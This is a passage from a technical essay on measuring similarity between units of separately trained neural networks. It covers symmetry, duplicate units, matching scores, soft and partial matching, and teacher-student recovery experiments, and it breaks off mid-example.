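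Similarly, in models of biological networks, *Fibration symmetries uncover the building blocks of biological networks* (2020) describes the nodes in an orbit as synchronous, meaning that they change in step. But in other graphs, nodes in the same orbit can differ in ways the graph does not record. Two leaves of a friendship network, for example, may be two different people who happen to know the same person. An answer key can record which is which, and the difference matters to someone trying to identify an anonymous user. Two hidden units in one orbit have no such unrecorded difference. They respond alike to every possible input and have the same effect on the rest of the network, so naming either one as the correct partner in an answer key is arbitrary.

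### Symmetries that also move the inputs

The proof fails at its first step if the automorphism may permute the inputs. For example, in the network f(x₁, x₂) = relu(x₁) + relu(x₂), swapping the two hidden units and the two inputs together leaves every weight unchanged. A program that searched for automorphisms without holding the inputs fixed would therefore put both hidden units in one orbit, even though on the input (1, 0) one outputs 1 and the other outputs 0.

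If φ moves the inputs, the induction instead proves that h_φ(i)(φx) = h_i(x), where φx is the input with its entries rearranged by φ. Unit φ(i) responds to the rearranged input as unit i responds to the original. The two units are structurally alike but detect different things.

Image classifiers contain many such units. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes curve detectors in the classifier InceptionV1 that come in ten rotated copies, with weights that rotate along with the curves. The middle layers contain many mirrored pairs, such as detectors for dog snouts that face left or right. One can test whether two detectors are rotated versions of each other by rotating pictures that activate the first and seeing whether the second responds. The symmetry is only approximate, and Olah and colleagues found some families with a member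 missing.

There are theoretical reasons to expect this. Suppose that rotating the input picture always rotates the network's output in the same way, as it should when a network outlines the objects in a photograph. Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* that each hidden layer must then have a matching symmetry, such as one that permutes its units. The proof excludes inactive and redundant units and assumes that the weights are *identifiable*, which roughly means that any other weights computing the same function differ only by symmetries such as relabelling. Mathematicians have proved identifiability for some choices of σ, including tanh, but it remains a hard open problem for relu. Bökman and Kahl show in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* that a network can respect a symmetry without every layer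 doing so, but they conjecture that convolutional networks trained to respect a symmetry will have it in each layer.

A correction for symmetry therefore has to hold the inputs fixed. Otherwise, a detector of left-facing snouts in one network would get full credit for matching a detector of right-facing snouts in another, even if the second network had no detector of left-facing snouts, which is a real difference between the two.

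### Why relabelling cannot lower a one-to-one score

According to *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026), which studies networks with deliberate asymmetries, a layer often learns roughly the same features in each training run, and the runs differ mainly by a permutation of its units. Permutation symmetry would be a serious problem for a one-to-one similarity score if the score were sensitive to the order of the units.

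It is not, because the score already takes the best of all the orders. Let S(i, j) be the similarity between unit i of network A and unit j of network B, and let the score be

max over π of Σ_i S(i, π(i)).

Relabeling the units of B with a permutation τ makes column j of the new table the old column τ(j). A matching π then has the total Σ_i S(i, τ(π(i))). As π runs through all the permutations, so does the composition τ∘π, so the possible totals and their maximum stay the same. In the three-unit table from the first section, the best total is 2.00 for any column order.

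This holds whenever the similarity depends only on how the two units respond. A search that instead matches units by weights, one layer at a time, may stop at a different matching if it starts from a different order. A search that found the true maximum would not have this problem.

Replacing a unit with its duplicate does not lower the score either. If b1 and b2 are duplicates, their columns in the table are identical, so swapping their partners leaves the total unchanged. Index accuracy would wrongly count the swap as two errors. The graph correction removes this miscount, which does not occur with a similarity score.

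Duplicates can still lower a one-to-one score if the two networks have different numbers of copies. Consider two networks with three hidden units each:

- X = relu(x₁) + relu(x₁) + 3 relu(x₂)
- Y = 2 relu(x₁) + 1.5 relu(x₂) + 1.5 relu(x₂)

X and Y both compute the earlier function f = 2 relu(x₁) + 3 relu(x₂) and contain the same two features. If x₁ and x₂ vary independently, the correlation between two units is 1 when they detect the same feature and 0 when they do not. One-to-one matching finds two perfect pairs, which leaves X's spare copy of relu(x₁) to be paired with Y's spare copy of relu(x₂), so the average similarity is 0.67. Semi-matching gives 1.00 in both directions.

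The networks can also differ in units that have no effect on the output, either because their outgoing weights are zero or because their contributions cancel. Theiss and colleagues prove that, in networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of parameter symmetries affects the hidden responses only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features. Using such changes, they constructed networks that compute exactly the same function but have nearly uncorrelated tables of similarities between inputs, as calculated from the hidden responses. Permuting the units does not change such a table.

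Rescaling by a positive number does not affect correlation, so these symmetries can lower a one-to-one score only through added or duplicated features. If an added feature has no counterpart in the other network, the low similarity is accurate as a comparison of units. Duplicates lower the score as if a feature were missing, even though the networks differ only in the number of copies. How much this matters in practice depends on how often trained networks contain duplicates.

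### When training produces duplicates

Duplicates are unlikely to arise by chance. Shahverdi and colleagues note that, for several practical designs, almost all weight settings contain no redundant units. Some theorists assume that there are none. In their main theorem, Dayan and colleagues require that no two units in a hidden layer have the same offset, which rules out any automorphism of the trained network that keeps the inputs fixed. But training does not pick weights at random, and there are reasons to think it can make units more alike.

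Ziyin (2024), in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, studied training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that engineers commonly use. The quantity to minimise is L(θ_a, θ_b) + γ(‖θ_a‖² + ‖θ_b‖²). Here L is the error on the data, θ_a and θ_b are the lists of weights (incoming and outgoing) that belong to two units, and γ is the strength of the penalty. Permutation symmetry means that L(θ_a, θ_b) = L(θ_b, θ_a). The theorem has two parts:

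1. If the two units are identical, they receive identical updates, so ordinary training never separates them.
2. If they differ, there is some strength γ₀ above which replacing both with their average lowers the total loss.

The second part follows from a short calculation. Replacing both units with their average reduces the sum of squared weights by ½‖θ_a − θ_b‖². The replacement lowers the total loss if γ times this reduction is greater than the increase in error on the data.

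For the two units of f = 2 relu(x₁) + 3 relu(x₂), the weights are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 3), with the outgoing weight last. The sum of their squares is 15. Two copies of the average, (0.5, 0.5, 2.5), have a sum of 13.5, so averaging reduces the weight penalty by 1.5γ. Suppose the network should reproduce f on the four inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The averaged network gives 2.5 instead of 2 on (1, 0) and 2.5 instead of 3 on (0, 1), and its mean squared error is 0.125. Averaging therefore lowers the total loss if γ is above about 0.083. If the inputs also included (1, −1), where the correct answer is 2 and the averaged network gives 0, γ would have to be much larger.

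The threshold is therefore low for units that do nearly the same job and high for those that don't. Ziyin mentions an extreme case in which the data determine only the sum of two weights, w₁ + w₂. Any penalty above zero then makes the two weights equal at the minimum.

The theorem compares two settings of the weights and does not show that training moves from one to the other. Ziyin also proves, under a mild assumption about the loss, that the units are identical at every minimum once the penalty strength γ is large enough. But a very strong penalty can make units identical by driving all their weights to zero, so this result is less informative than it sounds.

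Noise in training can have the same effect without any weight decay. Networks usually train on small random batches of data, so each update is based on a slightly different loss. When two units are almost identical, each update multiplies the gap between them by a factor that depends on the batch. Suppose the factor is 0.05 for half the batches and 2.05 for the other half. Two typical updates multiply the gap by 0.05 × 2.05, or about 0.10, so it shrinks rapidly even though the average factor is 1.05. With steps one-fiftieth as large, the factors would be 0.981 and 1.021. Their product is slightly above 1, so the units would drift apart. Small batches, noisy data and high learning rates (which make updates larger) therefore all favour identical units.

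*Stochastic Collapse* (2023) reports this happening in a network with only two hidden units, trained on random inputs with fresh label noise at every step. The weights of the two units became identical. Raising the learning rate sped up the collapse, but above a critical value the collapse no longer occurred. The arithmetic above has a similar limit, since steps 1.5 times as large would give factors of −0.425 and 2.575, and the gap would grow.

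The evidence from larger networks is less direct. Ziyin trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 picture set and measured the correlations between units in the layer before the output. Blocks of units that responded alike formed with weight decay but were rare without it. This agrees with the theorem, but strongly correlated units are not necessarily exact duplicates. The result also covers only that one layer, where units may be especially likely to become alike. In *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization* (2024), ordinary training of a four-layer network led to a low-rank solution, in which the units' responses vary along only a few independent directions. Removing the permutation symmetry prevented this. Duplicate units can produce low rank, but so can units that are mixtures of one another.

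At a small enough learning rate, training can make two different units nearly identical but never exactly identical. In *Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning*, Yang, Poggio and colleagues (2025) prove that one update multiplies the gap between two units by at least 1 − ηK and at most 1 + ηK, where η is the learning rate and K is a bound on how sharply the loss curves. If η is below 1/K, the gap can therefore never reach zero, but with ηK = 0.1, a hundred updates could shrink it to less than 1/30,000 of its original size. If η is above 1/K, different units can merge completely. Units that have merged never separate, whatever the learning rate. Yang and colleagues argue that η often rises above 1/K in real training.

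Duplicates may nevertheless be common in wide layers, as Ziyin, Xu and colleagues suggest in *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems* (2025). When a network starts with very small weights, its units are nearly identical, and in one experiment they separated in bursts that coincided with rapid learning. Weight decay can later push some of them back together. The paper conjectures that, after training with weight decay, any two units that are not identical must be at least a certain distance apart. Weight decay also limits how large the weights can be, so even a very wide layer would have room for only a limited number of different units, and the rest would have to be copies. Ziyin and colleagues prove only a special case, but if the conjecture holds more widely, two wide networks could easily have the same features in different numbers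 of copies, as X and Y do.

Boldi and colleagues looked for groups of equivalent units in three trained image classifiers with 400, 176 and 5,248 units. They could not merge any units when they required the incoming weights to agree exactly, as expected, because weights that start at random rarely agree to the last decimal place. When they allowed a moderate tolerance, the 400-unit network, the only fully connected one of the three, shrank to 305 units, and its accuracy fell from 97.76% to 97.53%. Correcting a matching score only for exact duplicates would therefore not have changed it for these networks, so a useful correction must include a rule for how similar two units must be to count as copies.

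## Scoring by groups of equivalent units

Suppose network A has four units that compute f, f, f and g, and network B has four that compute f, g, g and g, where f and g are uncorrelated. Both networks have the same two features, but with different numbers of copies of each.

### Unequal numbers of copies

A one-to-one matching of A and B can join one pair of f units and one pair of g units. The two f units left in A must then pair with the two g units left in B, at zero similarity, so the score is 2/4. Semi-matching gives 1 in both directions because every unit has a perfect counterpart. Another option is to ignore copies and measure the overlap of distinct features, which is the number of features that both networks have divided by the number that at least one of them has. Here it is 2/2.

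Now add a network C that computes f, f, f and h, where h is uncorrelated with f and g:

| Networks compared | One-to-one | Semi-matching | Overlap of distinct features |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A and C | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| A and a shuffled copy of A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

By the one-to-one score, A is closer to C than to B, although C lacks g and B has both of A's features.

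Index accuracy has a different problem in that it penalizes swaps between equivalent units. When A is compared with a shuffled copy of itself, a method that uses only responses can identify the g unit but has to match the three f units at random. A random ordering of three units puts one of them in the right place on average, so with the g unit also correct, the expected index accuracy is 2/4. The similarity score is still 1 because every f unit is paired with an f unit.

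More generally, let a_k and b_k be the numbers of copies of feature k in two layers of n units, and let different features be uncorrelated. At most min(a_k, b_k) pairs can join two copies of feature k, so

one-to-one score = (1/n) Σ_k min(a_k, b_k).

The score equals 1 exactly when a_k = b_k for every feature, so duplicates lower it only when the two networks have different numbers of copies. For example, if one layer has 99 copies of f and one of g, and the other has one copy of f and 99 of g, the score is only 0.02.

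### Soft matching

Soft matching, which Khosla and Williams developed for layers of different sizes, might seem to solve this problem, since it lets a unit divide its weight among several counterparts. Each of the N_A units in one layer has a weight of 1/N_A to send, and each of the N_B units in the other layer has room for 1/N_B. A plan P specifies the amount P(i, j) ≥ 0 that unit i sends to unit j, under two constraints:

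- Σ_j P(i, j) = 1/N_A for every unit i
- Σ_i P(i, j) = 1/N_B for every unit j

With S(i, j) for the correlation between the two units,

soft matching score = max over P of Σ_ij P(i, j) S(i, j).

This is a problem in optimal transport, the theory of moving goods at the lowest total cost. Khosla and Williams compare the units to warehouses. The warehouses in one layer must ship out everything they hold, and those in the other must each receive a fixed amount. If the cost of shipping from unit i to unit j is the squared distance between their response vectors, the square root of the lowest total cost is the soft matching distance, which mathematicians call the 2-Wasserstein distance. It is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from X to Y is never more than the distance from X to Z plus the distance from Z to Y.

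When the layers have equal sizes, splitting a unit's weight cannot raise the score. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, every plan is a weighted average of one-to-one matchings. The plan's total is the same weighted average of the matchings' totals, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. Soft matching therefore also gives A and B a score of 2/4. Three quarters of A's weight is on f units, but B's only f unit can receive just one quarter.

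Soft matching does not always help when the sizes differ, either. Let D be a network with one f unit and one g unit. A scores 0.75 against D, because D's f unit can take only half of the total weight. A network with units f, f, g and g scores 1 against D. The soft matching score therefore depends on each feature's share of the layer, not on the absolute number of copies.

The fixed totals do prevent one fault of semi-matching. In the three-network example from Khosla and Williams, the unrelated three-unit networks X and Y each have a perfect semi-matching score with the six-unit network Z. Under soft matching, each unit of X must send a weight of 1/3, but its counterpart in Z can receive only 1/6. The remaining 1/6 goes to units with no similarity to it, so the score is 0.5. Measuring the overlap of distinct features also gives 3/6, so a score can ignore copies without making wide networks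 look similar to everything.

Khosla and Williams used soft matching to test whether separately trained networks match in their single units or only in the overall geometry of their responses. They rotated one network's responses, which replaces each unit with a mixture of units but preserves the distances between the layer's responses to different inputs. The score fell steadily as the rotation increased, which would not happen if the networks matched only in geometry. It fell in early and late layers of image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds, and also between classifiers with different designs or different training images. The networks therefore share single-unit tuning at above-chance levels. Unequal copy numbers do not undermine this finding, since they would lower the score before rotation.

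### Leaving some units unmatched

Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026), in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, relax the fixed totals by matching only a fraction s of the total weight. Each unit may send or receive less than its full share, and the plan uses the best pairs available. To choose s, they plot the total mismatch between matched units against the share of weight left unmatched and pick the point where the curve bends most sharply. The resulting score no longer satisfies the triangle inequality, and the rule for choosing s can fail if the curve has no clear bend.

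In one simulation, Kapoor and colleagues compared a reference network of 100 units with two candidates. The first had counterparts of all 100 units plus 60 noise units. The second had 100 units, 80 of them with counterparts in the reference. Ordinary soft matching scored the second candidate higher, 0.415 to 0.339, because it had to match the first candidate's noise units. Partial matching scored the first higher, 0.715 to 0.645. In another simulation, two networks of 120 and 190 units had 100 true pairs. The rule gave s = 90/190, which excluded the noise but was slightly too low to include every true pair.

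For A and B, partial matching with s = 1/2 uses only perfect pairs, so their average similarity is 1. It typically leaves two of A's f units unmatched, just as it would if they had no counterpart in B.

This ambiguity affects one of the paper's results on real networks. Kapoor and colleagues trained two copies of the image classifier ResNet-18 from different seeds and generated the pictures that excite each unit most. The pictures were nearly identical for pairs among the best-matched 10% of units but looked different for pairs among the worst-matched 10%. The researchers took this as confirmation that the poorly matched units probably do different things. But a surplus f unit paired with a g unit would also produce two different pictures. Comparing each poorly matched unit with its semi-matching counterpart would show whether the other network lacks its feature.

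*Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) extends soft matching by matching whole layers as well as the units within them. It keeps the fixed totals for units, so unequal numbers of copies still lower the score.

### Building a score from groups

Graph alignment suggests another approach, since Li and Chen give credit for finding the right group of nodes. A similar score for learned units could work as follows:

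1. Split the inputs into two sets. Using the first set, group the units within each network that respond alike.
2. Represent each group by one response vector, taken either from a single member or from the average of all members after scaling.
3. Match the groups of the two networks one-to-one with the Hungarian algorithm.
4. On the second set of inputs, recompute the correlation of each matched pair. Count the pair as shared if the correlation is above a threshold.
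5. Divide the number of shared pairs by the number of distinct groups, which is the groups in A plus the groups in B minus the shared pairs.
6. Run the same steps on a version of B that has no real correspondence with A, and use the result as the chance level. Report (score − chance)/(1 − chance).
7. List the number of copies in each shared group separately.

For networks A and B, step 5 gives 2/(2 + 2 − 2) = 1. Step 7 gives three copies of f in A and one in B, and one copy of g in A and three in B.

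This procedure combines published parts, but no published score seems to include all of them. The closest is probably *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*. It records whether each unit is on or off for every input in a sample, drops units that are always on or always off, and groups units with identical on-off patterns. It records the size of each group, keeps one representative, and runs the Hungarian algorithm on the representatives. The distance between two patterns is the number of inputs on which exactly one unit is on, divided by the number on which at least one is on. A and B would correctly have a distance of 0.

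However, the metric averages only over matched pairs. Network A would also have a distance of 0 from a network that computes f, g, h and another feature, because the two extra groups would go unmatched without penalty. The on-off pattern also doesn't capture how strongly a unit responds, so in deeper layers it could group units that are active on the same inputs but respond most strongly to different ones.

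*Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* reports only one experiment, which compared two networks of 32 hidden units trained to tell whether a point lies inside an ellipse. All 32 units in each network were matched, so the experiment did not test the effect of grouping. The distance between the networks was 0.156, or 0.170 with a faster approximation. The paper describes this as relatively high similarity but does not report the distance expected by chance. Two unrelated units that are each on for half the inputs would have a distance of about 0.67, and choosing the best pairs among 32 units would lower the average.

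*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) introduced a different way to compare groups. A set of units in one network matches a set in the other if every unit in either set is, within a tolerance ε, a weighted sum of units in the other set. The score is the share of all units that belong to the largest such match. A and B score 8/8, since copies add nothing to what weighted sums can produce. But a network with units f and g would also match one with units f + g and f − g, even though no unit in one has the same responses as a unit in the other.

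Despite this leniency, Wang and colleagues found very low similarity in most convolutional layers of separately trained image classifiers, and almost none in deep networks. Unequal numbers of copies cannot explain this result, because they do not affect the score. However, the result depends on ε, and Wang and colleagues do not settle whether the networks really differ or the measure is unsuitable.

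### Held-out inputs and the chance level

Step 4 uses new inputs because the best of many candidates can look like a match by chance. Suppose a unit has no counterpart among 512 candidates. With 100 inputs, chance correlations are typically around 0.1 in size, but the best of 512 will be about 0.3. On new inputs, the correlation of the chosen pair will average zero. Units within a network may also look like copies by chance, so a researcher should check the groups on the new inputs too.

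The chance level depends heavily on the number of dimensions. In three dimensions, a random direction has a 15% chance of having a cosine above 0.7 with a given direction, and a 73% chance with at least one of eight random directions. In 512 dimensions, the highest cosine between a given direction and 8,192 random ones is only about 0.17. A threshold of 0.7 is therefore nearly useless in three dimensions but very strict in 512.

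Published papers estimate chance in several ways. *PhysSAE* (2026), which trains SAEs on networks that solve physics equations, compares its matched cosines with those of two random dictionaries (sets of feature directions) of the same size. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) instead rotates one of the real dictionaries at random. In its experiments, no pair involving a rotated dictionary reached 0.7.

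For estimating the group score expected by chance, rotating a dictionary seems better than using a random one. Rotation turns all the feature directions together, so copies remain copies and the chance calculation uses the same groups, whereas a random dictionary would contain no copies. For neurons, the rotation that Khosla and Williams used would mix units and so break up duplicates. One could instead shuffle the order of B's inputs, using the same order for all of its units. This preserves every correlation within B but destroys the correspondence with A.

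### Thresholds do not define clean groups

Exact duplicates are easy to group because exact equivalence is transitive. If u responds exactly like v, and v exactly like w, then u responds exactly like w. Approximate equivalence is not transitive. For example, if directions v and w lie 45 degrees to either side of a direction u, each has a cosine of 0.707 with u, but their cosine with each other is 0. At a threshold of 0.7, u counts as equivalent to both v and w, but v and w do not count as equivalent to each other.

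*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* uses this threshold, counting features as paired across training runs if their cosine is above 0.7, and Lim, Dasari and colleagues use the same cut-off. It may work well enough for finding counterparts in another network, but grouping units within a network requires a higher one. If two units each have a correlation of r with a third, their correlation with each other can be as low as 2r² − 1, which is 0.62 for r = 0.9 and 0.96 for r = 0.99. To guarantee a correlation of at least 0.7 between any two units that resemble a third, r must be at least about 0.92.

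One remedy is to require every pair within a group to pass the threshold. Then v and w can't be in the same group, but u could join either of them. Suppose a program breaks the tie by taking units in numerical order and compares a network with a shuffled copy of itself. It might form the groups {u, v} and {w} in the original and {u, w} and {v} in the copy. If each group is represented by its average direction, the best matching has an average cosine of 0.92. The network would then score less than 1 against itself, and the score would depend on the order of the units, which doesn't affect a one-to-one similarity score. Exact ties are rare in real data, but a little noise could have the same effect on near-ties.

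A more basic problem is that loose thresholds can give any two networks a score of 1. As the threshold for grouping falls, more units merge, until each network is a single group. If the threshold for counting a pair as shared also falls, the two groups match. Subtracting the chance level exposes this, because unrelated networks would also score 1. Reporting the score and the number of groups at several thresholds would be more informative.

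Grouping features by direction could also merge features that respond to different things. Lim, Dasari and colleagues compared when features were active on the same text in SAEs trained on a small language model. For the SAEs that used 64 or 128 features at a time, a stable feature and its best match in another training run had a median correlation of 0.90. A feature and its nearest neighbour by direction in the same SAE had a median correlation of at most 0.03.

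Near-duplicates were rare in these SAEs, so correcting for copies would probably change little. As further evidence, Gerasimov and colleagues found that replacing semi-matching with one-to-one matching left the set of matched features almost the same. The two sets had an overlap of 0.978 (the features in both sets divided by those in either). If many features had shared the same best counterpart, the change should have had a larger effect.

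### Equal responses and different uses

Two units that respond identically can still have different outgoing weights. Both copies of f might support the same answer in one network but partly cancel each other in another. A score that compares only responses can't distinguish these cases. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* uses a stricter test for SAEs, counting a feature as shared only if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights select the same partner, with both similarities above 0.7. The encoder weights determine when a feature is active, and the decoder weights determine what it adds to the reconstructed activation. A similar test for neurons would compare outgoing weights, but only after matching the units of the next layer.

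Equal responses are also hard to establish from a sample of inputs. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) reports surprisingly many neurons that appeared to be duplicates, including 105 that respond to the marker at the start of a text. But when the researchers compared weights, they found very few literal duplicates. One possible explanation they give is that these neurons respond to the same common features but to different sets of rarer ones.

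Such a difference would barely lower the correlation. If a common feature accounts for 95% of the variation in each of two units, and unrelated rare features account for the rest, the units have a correlation of 0.95. A threshold of 0.9 would put them in one group and hide both rare features. This is a serious error if those features matter, for instance because they relate to rare but dangerous behaviour. Including inputs chosen to contain rare features would help if someone knows which features to look for.

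The choice of similarity measure also matters. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) compares units by the meaning of the concepts they represent, and defines redundancy as each unit's similarity to its closest neighbour, averaged over all units. Applying the same formula to the responses of network A would give (1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.75. But the paper warns that units with similar meanings may have different functions. A unit for a zebra's stripes and one for a striped fish are close in meaning, but a model needs both to tell the two animals apart.

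### Whether to discard copy numbers

The number of copies of feature f doesn't affect whether B has it, but it does affect the geometry of the hidden responses. In the table of similarities between inputs that Theiss and colleagues analyse, three equal copies of a feature count three times as much as one. Rescaling a unit's responses by √3 also triples its contribution. With enough added, duplicated and rescaled features, networks that compute quite different functions can reach the same highest and lowest similarity to a given reference.

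Theiss and colleagues also found a case in which a feature's total contribution to this geometry is meaningful. It concerns networks with one hidden layer whose sum of squared weights is the smallest possible for the function they compute. Under certain conditions, each feature in such a network contributes to the geometry in proportion to its effect on the output.

The number of copies remains arbitrary even then. For example, a network can compute 4 relu(x₁) with one unit, as 2 relu(2x₁), or with two units that each compute √2 relu(√2 x₁). Both versions have the same total squared weight, 8, and the same total squared response. This suggests reporting each group's total squared response alongside its number of copies. In a network far from the minimum, however, that total also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

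The best argument for keeping copy numbers comes from wide image classifiers. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) found that above a critical width, the units of the last hidden layer tended to split into groups that carried the same information and differed from one another only by independent noise. The number of groups grew in proportion to the width. This redundancy appeared only when training included regularization (measures against overfitting, such as weight decay) and reached zero error on the training data.

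According to the 2025 thesis *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, wider networks become more accurate because they average over more of these copies. Averaging m copies with independent noise divides the variance of the noise by m. Two networks with the same features but different numbers of copies can therefore differ in accuracy. They can also respond differently to damage, since deleting one unit could remove f from network B but not from network A.

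The copies that Doimo and colleagues describe are whole sets of units, and a unit in one set need not have a duplicate in another, so grouping single units by correlation could miss the redundancy. Wang and colleagues' method might detect this redundancy because it compares what sets of units can produce together.

Noise also complicates the choice of a representative in step 2. Suppose the noise in each copy has a quarter of the variance of the feature. Single copies from two networks then have a correlation of 0.80, while averages of four copies have a correlation of 0.94. A score that averages within groups would therefore depend on the number of copies. Using a single copy from each group avoids this, but makes noisy features look less similar than they are.

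## Experiments where the true features are known

A low matching score between two separately trained networks can mean that they have different features, or that they share features that the score doesn't reflect. Researchers can tell which only if they know the features in advance, so they have trained wide networks to imitate a smaller one whose neurons they know, and small networks to store features they generated themselves.

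### Students that imitate a teacher

Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2024), in *Expand-and-Cluster*, set out to recover the weights of a "teacher" network from its inputs and outputs alone. They trained "student" networks to reproduce the teacher's outputs. Students as wide as the teacher usually got stuck at a high error, so the researchers made them wider. For one teacher with 16 inputs and 4 hidden neurons, only 2 of 1,024 students of the same width succeeded, compared with 72 of 128 students eight times as wide.

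A student that matches its teacher exactly has zero loss. If it is wider than the teacher, it has neurons to spare, and Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, worked out what those neurons can do. Suppose a teacher neuron contributes a\*σ(w\*·x) to the output, where w\* is its list of incoming weights and a\* is its outgoing weight. The student's neurons then form two kinds of group:

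- A duplicate group copies a teacher neuron. Its members satisfy w_i = w\* for every i, and Σ_i a_i = a\*.
- A zero group has no effect on the output. Its members satisfy w_1 = w_2 = … = w_q, and Σ_i a_i = 0. The shared incoming weights can be anything. A single neuron with an outgoing weight of zero also counts.

If the neurons have offsets, these must also be equal within each group.

Şimşek and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a zero-loss student with one hidden layer contains only copies of teacher neurons, neurons with outgoing weights of zero, and groups of neurons that cancel out. It has at least one copy of every teacher neuron. The student must match the teacher on all possible inputs, and the smallest network that computes the function must be unique apart from the order of its neurons. The activation function σ must also have no symmetry around zero, which excludes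 relu and tanh. In a test with a suitable σ, they trained 50 students of 10 neurons each on a teacher with 4 neurons, and all 50 reached zero loss. Of the 500 student neurons, 34 had outgoing weights of zero and 54 belonged to pairs that cancelled out. The rest copied teacher neurons or belonged to larger cancelling groups.

Martinelli and colleagues extended this catalogue to neurons with offsets and to the functions that engineers commonly use for σ. They added several types:

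- A constant neuron has incoming weights of zero, so it contributes the same amount, aσ(b), for every input. The offsets in the next layer can cancel this.
- A linear group contributes a plain linear function. With relu, for example, relu(z) − relu(−z) = z, so two neurons with opposite incoming weights and outgoing weights of 1 and −1 add z to the output. Another linear group can cancel it.
- A linear duplicate group copies a teacher neuron with some or all of the signs reversed. Because relu(−z) + z = relu(z), a student can use relu(−z) in place of relu(z) and let a linear group supply the missing z.
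- An off-bound neuron has its threshold outside the range of the data, so it is constant or linear on every input it receives. These appear in students whose loss is nearly but not exactly zero.

When units are matched by response, the effect of a reversed sign depends on the activation function. If z follows a normal distribution centred on zero, relu(z) and relu(−z) have a correlation of −0.47, so a matching score would treat them as different units. The correlation between tanh(z) and tanh(−z) is exactly −1, so a score that ignores the sign of the correlation would match them.

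### A one-to-one score for two students

Suppose the teacher computes 2σ(x₁) + 3σ(x₂), and two students with four neurons each have learned it perfectly:

- P = 2σ(x₁) + 3σ(x₂) + σ(x₃) − σ(x₃)
- Q = 0.5σ(x₁) + 1.5σ(x₁) + 3σ(x₂) + 0σ(x₄)

P has a zero group of two neurons. Q has a duplicate group for σ(x₁) and a zero group of one neuron. If the inputs again vary independently, only neurons with the same input correlate. One-to-one matching pairs the σ(x₁) and σ(x₂) neurons perfectly across the two students. The two neurons left in P respond to x₃, while in Q one responds to x₁ and the other to x₄, so none of them match. The score is therefore 2/4, even though the students compute the same function.

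Copies account for only part of the loss. Grouping the neurons that respond alike leaves three groups in each student. The students share two of these groups, so the overlap of distinct features is 2/(3 + 3 − 2) = 0.5. Getting a score of 1 also requires adding up the outgoing weights in each group and dropping any group whose sum is zero. But that would hide a real difference between the hidden layers, since P responds to x₃ and Q does not.

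For wider students, the theorem by Şimşek and colleagues implies a minimum score. Every zero-loss student contains at least one copy of each of the teacher's r neurons. Two such students that are ρ times as wide as the teacher therefore have at least r perfect pairs among their ρr neurons, a share of 1/ρ. The minimum is a half, a quarter and an eighth for students two, four and eight times as wide. The actual share could be higher, since spare neurons may also match. Martinelli and colleagues did not compute one-to-one scores between their students, so their experiment does not show how close real scores come to this minimum.

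### Recovering the teacher by clustering

Zero groups can have any incoming weights, so they usually differ from one student to the next, whereas copies of the teacher's neurons reappear in every student. Martinelli and colleagues use this to separate the two:

1. Train students of increasing width for a short time, to find a width that allows nearly zero loss.
2. Train N students of that width from different random starts. Most of the experiments used between 10 and 50.
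3. Pool the incoming weights of all the neurons in the students' first hidden layer, and repeatedly merge the closest clusters. If σ allows reversed signs, first give all the weight vectors a common sign. For relu, compare directions only, because the scale is arbitrary.
4. Stop merging at the distance that gives the most large clusters, where "large" means having at least a chosen fraction of N members. Discard small clusters and any whose members point in different directions.
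5. Replace each remaining cluster with one neuron. Take its incoming weights from the student with the lowest loss, and add up the outgoing weights of that student's copies.
6. For a deeper network, keep the recovered layer fixed, train new students on its output and repeat. Finally, fine-tune the whole network.

Retraining after each layer also makes the weights in deeper layers comparable, because all the new students receive their inputs from the same recovered layer, in the same order.

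The main test used 150 artificial teachers, designed to be hard to imitate, with 2 to 32 inputs and 2, 4 or 8 hidden neurons. With students four times as wide as the teacher, the method recovered 118 teachers (79%). In 111 of those cases it also found the exact number of neurons, and in the other 7 it found at most four too many. For one teacher with 4 neurons, none of the 20 students of the same width reached zero loss, but clustering recovered the teacher from students two, four or eight times as wide. Most of the failures involved teachers with many hidden neurons per input. Students of these teachers were slow to train, so the failures probably came from training rather than clustering.

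The method also worked fairly well on teachers trained to classify pictures. For a teacher with 256 hidden neurons trained on handwritten digits, it found about 258, and their incoming weights had almost exactly the same directions as the teacher's. The paper's abstract gives the excess of neurons as less than 10%, but it was larger for 5 of the 15 teachers in the main comparison. In the worst case, the method found about 123 neurons for a relu teacher with 64. For the digit networks, the researchers had to leave out pixels that hardly vary, such as those in the corners. Training never changes the weights from such pixels, so copies of the same neuron keep different random values there. The same problem could affect any method that matches units by their weights.

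### Near-duplicates that are not redundant

Clustering treats small differences between copies as errors of training, but these differences can affect a network's output. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on regression tasks and found that the incoming weights of two neurons often drew closer together while their outgoing weights grew without limit, one positive and the other negative. The two neurons' responses became almost identical, but the large outgoing weights magnified the small difference between them.

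For example, let σ be softplus, a smooth version of relu, and consider the pair

50σ(1.01x) − 50σ(0.99x).

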